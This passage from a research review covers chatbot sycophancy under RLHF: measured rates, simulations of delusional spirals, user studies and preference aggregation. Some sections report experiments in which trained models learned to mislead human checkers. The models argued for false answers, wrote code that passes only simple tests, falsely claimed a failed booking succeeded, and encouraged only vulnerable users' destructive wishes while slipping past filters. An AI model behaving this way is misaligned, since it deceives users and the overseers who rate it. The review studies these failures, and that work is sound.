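λ sets the size of the penalty. They derive the smallest value that stops training from increasing agreement, which is zero if training would not have increased it anyway. In the 60% example, λ is 0.405, exactly enough to cancel the raters' preference, and the model that started at 30% stays there at any β. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty should therefore preserve as much as possible of what RLHF teaches.

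The penalty does not remove sycophancy that a model already had, since the model in the example still agrees with the false belief 30% of the time. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar signal. It is unclear how much of RLHF's benefit a real model would keep with the penalty.

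The penalty also requires a program that can detect agreement. Users often reveal a belief in how they frame a question, for example by asking why experts lie about climate change. A reply can implicitly endorse that belief by accepting the premise or leaving out the evidence against it. Such replies are hard to tell from neutral ones, and a model under strong optimisation pressure may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

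Bhattacharjee and colleagues' sycophancy grader matched the majority verdict of human judges on 275 of 299 examples, or 92%. That may be accurate enough to measure sycophancy, but a model trained with the grader could learn to exploit the remaining 8%. In the main tests, the grader also had labels, prepared in advance, for whether each user's claim was valid. Ordinary conversations don't come with such labels.

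### Sycophancy in recent models

Researchers in the same Meta study made one of the broadest recent measurements of sycophancy. They sent 14 models 3,298 messages written as if from particular imaginary users and designed to invite agreement. The models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. So sycophancy is not inevitable in a modern chatbot, but some widely used models showed it in almost half of these deliberately difficult cases. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not later releases such as Claude Opus 5.

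Users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement received the agreement they wanted at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to correction.

Personal information made every model more sycophantic. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic, so the figures don't measure how often real memory features cause the problem.

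Other tests give very different rates. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which simple statements of opinion led models from seven families to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. Such numbers are useful for comparing models on the same test, but they don't show whether sycophancy has declined over time.

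Flattery is harder to measure in personal advice because the questions often have no correct answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Open models sided with the poster 75.0% of the time when the top-rated reply had judged the poster to be in the wrong. When users said they intended to cause harm, 34.4% of the model replies that took an explicit position endorsed the plan.

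### Does sycophancy disappear without human raters?

Yao and colleagues looked for sycophancy in models that no rater had yet influenced. They compared 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. Each multiple-choice question appeared with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how far the claim reduced the lead of the model's original answer over the suggested one. This matters because a model that rarely changes its answers may simply have started with a larger lead.

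Every base model shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. The models must have learned this deference from ordinary text, where experts' statements are more likely to be true. Giving in to objections had a different origin. Base models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but all the versions with further training abandoned theirs more often. Some of these versions had only learned to imitate example answers and had not yet trained on preference ratings, so the ratings can't be the sole cause.

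Researchers disagree about when in training the behaviour begins. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which small base models abandoned their answers about half the time under a simple challenge, and another in which this tendency grew mainly during preference training. The results probably differ in part because researchers use different methods to question base models, which have not learned to hold a conversation.

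Replacing human raters with AI graders doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers used these rubrics to train a small Llama model. After 1,000 steps, its average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9%, compared with 36.9% under rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The difference was modest, but it grew throughout training and appeared for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause trouble; among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that an AI grader can introduce sycophancy, but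 it did not measure how often this happens in commercial training.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that developers should teach models what to avoid instead of what people prefer. Cheng reasons that an error such as a false statement can be identified on its own, whereas a judgement that one reply is "better" mixes accuracy with tone and agreement. The paper contains no experiments. It claims that Claude is less sycophantic because Anthropic relies on written principles, and cites Sharma and colleagues as evidence. But Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on nearly every question, and that GPT-4 was the assistant least affected by users' suggested answers. Prohibitions may work well for checkable facts, but they are harder to write for advice about a quarrel, where the right amount of support depends on what happened.

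Some methods that don't use human raters reduce sycophancy. Wei and colleagues generated examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion of it, and trained PaLM models on them. The larger models stopped accepting false sums, and on questions of opinion the models repeated the user's view up to 10% less often. The smallest model, however, began to agree with every false sum, perhaps because it could not distinguish true claims from false ones.

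Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a model to take other affected people into account when giving personal advice. If a researcher asks whether to let AI write their conference reviews, the model identifies people with a stake in the decision, such as the researchers whose papers are under review. It then writes several replies and predicts whether each person would accept them. Training favours replies that everyone would accept over replies that at least one person would veto. This reduced endorsement of harmful plans from 34.4% to 3.4%. In the Reddit conflicts where the top-rated reply had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the model still sided with the poster about a third of the time, down from three quarters.

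## How do the system and its users change each other?

A flattering reply can change the person who reads it, and that person's next message or rating then affects the system. This feedback loop can run through conversation or training. In a conversation loop, the model stays fixed. Its reply strengthens the user's belief, the user expresses that belief more often, and the model agrees again. In a training loop, the developer trains the model on people's reactions, so the model can score better by changing or misleading the people who judge it.

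### A simulated conversation, round by round

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of the conversation loop to test whether sycophancy could produce false certainty even in a user who reasons perfectly. They were responding to reports of people who became certain of outlandish beliefs during long chats, which many commentators blame on sycophancy. For example, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family.

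The simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe, but the user starts out 50% sure of each. In each round, the user first states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to current belief, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time. The bot then privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points away from it.

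Next, the bot chooses which headline to report. An impartial bot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing a headline if necessary. Finally, the user, who assumes the bot is impartial, revises their belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Each report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies the odds a user gives that claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. An undecided user moves from 50% to 60% sure after one report, 69% after two and 77% after three. A report that vaccines are safe cancels one of these steps. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, the user must hear 12 more reports for it than against it.

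The researchers set the threshold for a "catastrophic delusional spiral" at 99% confidence, because somebody that confident might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination. They varied the share of sycophantic replies from zero to 100% in steps of ten points, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level.

With an impartial bot, hardly any users became certain of the falsehood, because that takes a long run of misleading headlines, which has a probability below 1%. The share of users who did rose with sycophancy, and was significantly higher than with the impartial bot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. With a fully sycophantic bot, it reached one half. Such a bot gives the user no information about vaccines, so the user becomes certain of whichever opinion happened to come up first, and that opinion is false half the time.

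The false belief grows because it affects what evidence the user gets next. Suppose half of the bot's replies are sycophantic. An undecided user has a 45% chance of hearing next that vaccines are dangerous, so the replies still lean towards the truth. The chance rises to 50% for a user who is 60% convinced of the danger, and to 65% for one who is 90% convinced. Beyond 60%, the replies tend to push the user further from the truth, even though the bot's rule doesn't favour the false belief over the true one.

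Comparing the sycophantic bot with one that invented claims at random, whatever the user had said, helps to separate the effect of flattery from the effect of falsehood. The random bot also led some users to false certainty, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every level above zero.

### Truthful bots and warned users

To see if preventing fabrication would help, Chandra and colleagues tested a sycophantic bot that could choose which headlines to report, but only from true ones. False certainty became less common, but it still increased with the level of sycophancy. At levels of 10% and above, it was significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

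A bot that says only true things can still mislead by selecting what to report, because it usually has something that agrees with the user. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two headlines will support that view 64% of the time, and the bot can report that one. An impartial bot would report an alarming headline only 40% of the time.

The researchers also tested a user who was warned that the bot might be sycophantic but not told how often. After each reply, this user revised two estimates, one about vaccines and one about the bot. The warning greatly reduced false certainty. When most replies were sycophantic, the user detected the sycophancy and learned to ignore the bot. Moderate sycophancy was harder to detect, and when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, false certainty remained significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

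When the researchers combined the two remedies, false certainty was less common than among unwarned users, but it still rose with sycophancy. At sycophancy rates of 20% or more, it was significantly more common than with an impartial bot. Warned users were more vulnerable to the truthful bot than to the one that invented headlines. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions. Some of the remaining increases were small, but even a small increase could affect many people if a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

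In the simulation, even a user who reasons perfectly can become certain of something false, so false certainty doesn't prove that a user was careless. The simulation doesn't measure how common such certainty is among real people. The researchers set its parameters by hand, and the figure of one half describes a bot that never conveys any information. They cite a measured sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% for leading models, but only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They also report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates without changing the overall pattern.

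Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but this is true only if the rest of the simulation is realistic. The simulated user has no other source of information and never stops talking about vaccines, whereas a real person can ask a doctor or close the app. But real people may also be more vulnerable, because they can enjoy the agreement or become attached to the chatbot.

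Some evidence from actual conversations fits the simulation. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, both continued to spiral after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. But reporters learned of these men because things had gone badly, so their cases are weak evidence of how often suspicion protects people. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms in AI-associated delusions, cites a study by Moore and colleagues in which replies that endorsed a user's delusions were associated with longer conversations. The endorsement may have kept users talking, or the chatbot may have endorsed more delusions when users were already absorbed.

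### What happens to real users?

Experiments on ordinary users have mostly measured milder effects than delusion. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

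Participants who received the sycophantic replies felt more strongly that they were in the right and were less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the two imagined settings and 10% lower in the live chat, where the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

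They nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. In one of the imagined settings, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought less of the advice when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much.

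These experiments compared approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in willingness to apologise came from flattery reducing it and how much came from criticism increasing it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the *Science* paper, did include a neutral chatbot. This chatbot presented several perspectives, and a second processing step removed any validating language. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one did. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues,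 because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, but it suggests that criticism may account for part of the gap they found.

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations about personal matters in which they were considering, or had already taken, an unwise step, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Their certainty in their views stayed flat or declined slightly, though it should have grown if flattery steadily reinforced itself in everyday advice. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain than users of the neutral one, and there was no significant effect on intellectual humility.

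This study is the best available evidence against a rapid spiral in typical users, but it did not test the conditions Chandra and colleagues simulated. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, each conversation lasted at most 20 turns, and participants chose from 16 topics instead of returning to a single belief for weeks.

Their feeling that the chatbot understood them did grow. By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral chatbot on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70, though they didn't spend significantly less time with other people. These differences are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, but they matter for the conversation loop because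 friends and family are often the ones who would question a belief that a chatbot keeps confirming.

### Noticing flattery and wanting it anyway

Warnings work only if users treat flattery as a reason for doubt. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written between July and December 2025. Many users devised their own tests for flattery. Some proposed deliberately bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object. Others pretended to be somebody else, rephrased a question to see whether the answer reversed, or gave the same prompt to a rival chatbot.

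Users who disliked the flattery wrote custom instructions, skipped the compliments or switched products. One user suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of a food instead of asking whether it had caused an illness. In terms of the simulation, a neutral question breaks the loop at the first step, because the user gives the bot no opinion to agree with. But people then have to hide what they think just when they may most want to discuss it.

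Others, including people dealing with trauma, loneliness or low self-esteem, valued the agreement as emotional support, and some credited it with saving their lives. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings towards sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.5% expressed serious concern. These figures are rough because they come from counting words associated with particular emotions. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are also not typical users. The posts show that some users keep using ChatGPT even when they recognise its flattery, but not whether the support helped in the long run.

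Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar preference when they let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots. Most (54.6%) preferred the sycophantic one to a neutral one and one that challenged the user. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer who selected a version by this vote would have released the sycophantic one.

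### From people to a machine and on to other people

A bias can also pass through an AI system from one group of people to another. Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* with an image classifier, which is much simpler than a chatbot. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

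The researchers trained the classifier on these answers, and it answered "more sad" about 65% of the time. As with RLHF, training amplified a slight human bias, in this case because the rest of the data was so inconsistent. When the researchers trained the classifier on accurate labels with a three-point tilt towards "sad", its tilt stayed at three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time.

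New participants then judged faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the two disagreed. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's also shifted, from 49.9% "more sad" at the start to 61.4% in the final block. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. Participants also picked up less bias from the classifier when they thought its answers came from a person.

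The classifier gave the same answer to everyone, so sycophancy played no part in this experiment. The new participants' biased answers also did not go back into the classifier's training data, so the experiment did not include a complete training loop. Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate AI improved people's judgements, so this kind of influence is harmful only when the system is already biased.

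### When a prediction changes what it predicts

Feeding the changed answers back into training would create a version of a problem that social scientists discussed throughout the 20th century, in which a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure if customers rush to withdraw their money. Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which the developer fits a model to the available data and the release of that model changes the data.

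*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, uses θ for the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. The quality of the released model is then

performance after release = average score of model θ on data from D(θ)

θ appears twice here, rather than once as in ordinary machine learning, because the data depend on which model the developer releases. As the overview *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, a model can therefore do well either by fitting people better or because people change to fit it.

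Suppose 30% of the carpet retailer's customers initially prefer breezy advice to careful advice. Because people get used to the style, each percentage point of breezy replies adds half a percentage point to that 30%. The developer keeps adjusting the share of breezy replies to match the share of customers who prefer them. With 30% breezy replies, the preference rises to 45%. After the developer matches that, it rises to 52.5%, and both figures eventually settle at 60%. The model now predicts its customers' taste exactly, but half of the people who prefer breezy advice do so because of the model.

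High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a system has left people unchanged. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions affect them, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) looks at the same problem from the side of the learning system. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, a developer may judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The developer intends it to improve by learning what users like, but it could also improve by changing its users, so that those who remain have more predictable tastes.

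Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive didn't exist. A recommender may ignore an incentive to influence its users under one training method and start acting on it under another, even if the developer keeps the same measure of success. A chatbot rewarded for single replies gets little credit for making the user more dependent next month. It could get much more if it were rewarded for return visits or for satisfaction over a whole conversation.

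### Raters persuaded of wrong answers

A model can benefit from people's weaknesses without changing their tastes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes answers more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The models had about 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024.

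The researchers hired 35 people to check the reading answers and 10 students with programming experience to check the code. The checkers had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. Checkers approved this version's answers 9.4 percentage points more often than the model's answers before training, although its accuracy had barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 70.2% of its answers after training, up from 46.7% before.

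A second reward model imitated human judgements of this particular task. After the language model was trained with it, the checkers made the wrong decision 58.5% of the time, up from 42.9% and worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The language model had learned to select or fabricate supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. They noticed that people usually check code with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people look for and still failed on difficult cases. The error rate of people checking the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

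Nobody had instructed the models to deceive. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to insert flaws in code, but it did no better than chance on theirs. However, their results depend on the short time limits. Checkers with an hour per passage would probably have caught more errors, but a developer that needs very many ratings may be unwilling to pay for that time.

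### Bad behaviour for the few who reward it

Averages can hide a training loop that harms only some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with these users, other language models supplied the ratings, and the researchers trained the model on the conversations rated especially good or bad.

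The researchers gave a safety-trained model four kinds of task. In one, it tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to news of the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

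In another task, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a destructive wish, such as returning to drugs. At first, all of them rewarded encouragement. Because this was unrealistic, the researchers repeated the experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their destructive wishes, while it gave the others appropriate advice. Nearly all conversations in a random sample would have looked fine to an evaluator.

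The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data. This worked better, but in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

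The experiment shows what training can do with exploitable feedback, but not how much real feedback is exploitable. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They also had a language model describe the vulnerable ones as gullible or overdependent on the therapist, which probably made them easier to recognise than real vulnerable people. But a chatbot with memory may have months of information about each user, far more than the short descriptions in the experiment.

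Both sets of results come from models that are now outdated. They show that training on approval can produce misleading and selectively harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how often this happens in the much larger systems in use in 2026, which companies train on a mixture of rewards. *RLHS* (2025) reports that, in three simulated consulting tasks, models trained on immediate feedback gave less useful advice than models trained on feedback that took later consequences into account. It did not repeat either experiment, but its results suggest the same weakness in ratings that people give before they know how things turned out.

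### Rating advice after the consequences

A user who has just read "your ticket is booked" will probably give a thumbs-up, but would give a thumbs-down after being turned away at the airport. A developer could ask for the rating later, but this is slow, many users will never answer, and after several months it may be impossible to tell which reply caused the result.

Before evaluators rate a reply, *RLHS* shows them a simulated account of what happened to the user who followed it, so they don't have to wait for the real outcome. The paper reports that this significantly increased the benefit users got from the advice compared with standard RLHF, while satisfaction stayed high. The evidence comes from simulated tasks and experiments with people. The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training, but all the training concerned AI consultants.

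The method depends on how accurately it simulates the future. It is fairly easy to predict what happens to a traveller without a ticket, but much harder to predict how a marriage will change after one partner follows a chatbot's advice. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. A simulator that shares the model's mistakes could also make bad advice appear to work.

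The timing of feedback also matters. In another of Williams and colleagues' tasks, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave further ratings after they had acted. The experience was pleasant at first, so these later ratings rewarded the model for playing down the risks. Feedback given after users act helps only if it comes late enough to reflect the harm.

Even feedback collected long afterwards may not reveal bad advice if the advice has changed the user's judgement. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion to break off a friendship may be satisfied a year later, partly because the chatbot has kept saying that the friend was at fault. That person never learns whether an apology would have saved the friendship. To judge the advice, a developer would need the friend's side of the story, or a comparison with similar people who received different advice.

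Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, propose measuring effects on other people directly. One model would write possible replies, and a second would predict their social consequences, such as whether the other person in a conflict would become defensive or more open. The second model would learn from records of how conversations affected the people in them, instead of from ratings of single replies. The paper is an opinion piece and includes no experiment. Compton and Nagendran acknowledge that the system could misjudge the communication styles of other cultures, and they warn that users might learn to behave in ways that please the model instead of ways that work with real people.

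## Whose norms does the system learn?

Honest, careful and well-informed people can disagree about what good advice is. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to miss a cousin's wedding because of an important week at work. Some raters think an adviser should help the user do what they want, while others think it should remind the user of what they owe their family. Neither group has made a mistake, but the developer is training one model, which will need a default answer.

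### Preferences and norms

A preference is what a rater likes, and a social norm is what a group expects of someone in a given role. The two can conflict within one person. A patient may enjoy hearing that his drinking is harmless but still expect a doctor to warn him about it.

When a patient compares two replies on a rating screen, his click doesn't show whether he chose the one he liked or the one he thinks a doctor should give. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers ask raters which reply best meets a criterion, such as being helpful or unbiased, and then often call the answers preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that this confuses a judgement about one norm with what a person prefers all things considered. A rater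 may honestly mark a cheerful reply as more helpful and still think a doctor shouldn't give it.

### How many norms become one default

Rating instructions determine which norm raters apply, and developers sometimes mix ratings made under different instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the comparisons by which reply was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained one reward model on each half and another on both. They tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

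The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks. The one trained on harmlessness did so for 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at identifying which replies were helpful. The one trained on both did so for 25.1%. Its training data didn't show which instruction each rater had followed, so it learned a compromise that nobody had chosen.

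What a system learns also depends on who rates its answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families. These customers prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

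Recent data suggest that different groups of raters would teach a model different norms about when to contradict someone. In a 2026 comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators in five countries did not. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence of differences between countries. National norms can also influence how researchers measure sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared models' advice with replies from Reddit users and professional columnists, and caution that these replies probably reflect American norms.

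A standard reward model gives each reply a single score, whoever is asking. This treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as random errors about a shared truth, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on combining feedback. Many developers also replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before training, so a 51 to 49 win is recorded the same way as a 99 to 1 win.

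### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning combines raters' hidden differences by a voting rule called Borda count, named after an 18th-century French mathematician. In this setting,

Borda count of a reply = average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other replies

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the replies in the same order as their Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper on ranking players in tournaments.

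An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose 23 raters rank three replies as follows.

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Of the 23 raters, 15 prefer reply C to A and 10 prefer it to B, so C's Borda count is 54%, compared with 52% for B and 43% for A. C therefore wins under the Borda count, although it has the fewest first choices. Instant runoff, which eliminates the reply with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, selects A. A third method, ranked pairs, selects B. The raters were honest and consistent, and the winner depends entirely on how the developer combines their rankings.

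Borda count tends to favour replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate. This can produce sensible compromises, but critics object that it rewards blandness.

The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose the model writes a paraphrase of B, and raters choose between the two versions at random but otherwise keep the same opinions. B's Borda count becomes 51.4% and C's falls to 50.7%, so B now wins. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the training data can affect the reward model's scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but the developer must first decide how to measure closeness.

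### Small gains and large losses

Comparisons also leave out how much each person has at stake. Suppose 100 users tell a chatbot that they plan to leave their jobs and work for themselves. Ninety have savings, and each gains 1 unit of benefit from an affirming reply compared with a cautious one. The other ten have no savings, and each loses 20 units if the chatbot encourages them. The total effect of the affirming reply is

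90 × 1 − 10 × 20 = −110

If all 100 users honestly choose the reply that is better for them, the affirming reply wins 90% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, its score is higher by

ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 = 2.2

A model that gave the affirming reply 30% of the time before training would give it 79% of the time after training at β = 1 and 97% at β = 2. These percentages would be the same if the ten users lost only 2 units each, which would make the total effect plus 70, because the comparisons record which reply each user prefers but not how strongly.

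More data of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank replies correctly by average benefit from such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. Standard training does rank them correctly in some cases, such as when hidden differences between people add the same kind of random variation to every reply. It fails here because the affirming reply's effects vary much more from person to person than the cautious reply's do.

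The researchers propose a reward model that learns a range of scores for each reply, so that a developer can avoid replies whose range includes very low scores. On the jailbreaks, this reduced the preference for harmful answers from 25.1% to 13.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. A developer could use the model to detect that users disagree about the affirming reply, but not to find out whether the ten would lose 2 units or 20.

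A system that counts how strongly people feel may cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. The calculation above also assumes that one person's loss can be weighed against another's gain, which people don't always accept.

### Would a better voting rule help?

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, implies that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options violates at least one of several reasonable conditions, unless a single person decides everything. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a rule openly instead of adopting one by accident. They suggest replacing the lone rater with a jury and combining the jurors' rankings by a stated rule. They also suggest selecting raters the way citizens'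 assemblies select members, so that the raters represent the people the system affects.

A fairer selection of raters would help the students in the Pell Grant example if the original raters had been unusually rich, but not the ten users without savings, because they really are a minority. Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all choose the affirming reply when there are only two replies and the split is 90 to 10.

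*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward model can score a reply above one that every rater preferred to it. Such a model calculates a score as a weighted sum of a reply's features. The same weights must fit every comparison, so training can get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit the others better.

One alternative method starts from the Copeland rule, which ranks each reply by how many others it beats in a majority vote. The method fills the ranking from the top, considers only orders that the linear model can produce, and never places a reply above another that all the raters preferred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists four conditions that the method satisfies, including respect for unanimous choices. A later paper, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), reports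 a trainable method that violates these conditions less often than standard training on artificial and real data. The paper leaves open whether the approach extends to non-linear models.

Ge and colleagues' method fixes a real defect, but it doesn't protect the ten users either. One of the four conditions requires the ranking to follow the majority on every pair when it can, so the method would also choose the affirming reply.

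Another approach, which Halpern and colleagues call a maximal lottery, lets the model vary its answers. It uses the mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average. For the 23 raters in the table, the model would give reply A 27% of the time, B 64% and C, the Borda winner, only 9%. But when one reply beats every other by majority vote, the model always gives that reply, so it would encourage all 100 users to leave their jobs.

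To protect the ten, a developer needs to learn how much they stand to lose, which numerical ratings could show. If everyone rated honestly, the affirming reply would average −1.1 and the cautious one would win. But if the scale stopped at −5, the ten could not report their full losses, and the affirming reply would win again.

Raters can also gain by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6 each. An honest rating would make the average 5, while a rating of 0 would lower it to 4, closer to what this rater wants. The median would be 6 either way. In the example of the 100 users, however, the median rating is plus 1, so using the median to resist exaggeration would also ignore the minority's losses.

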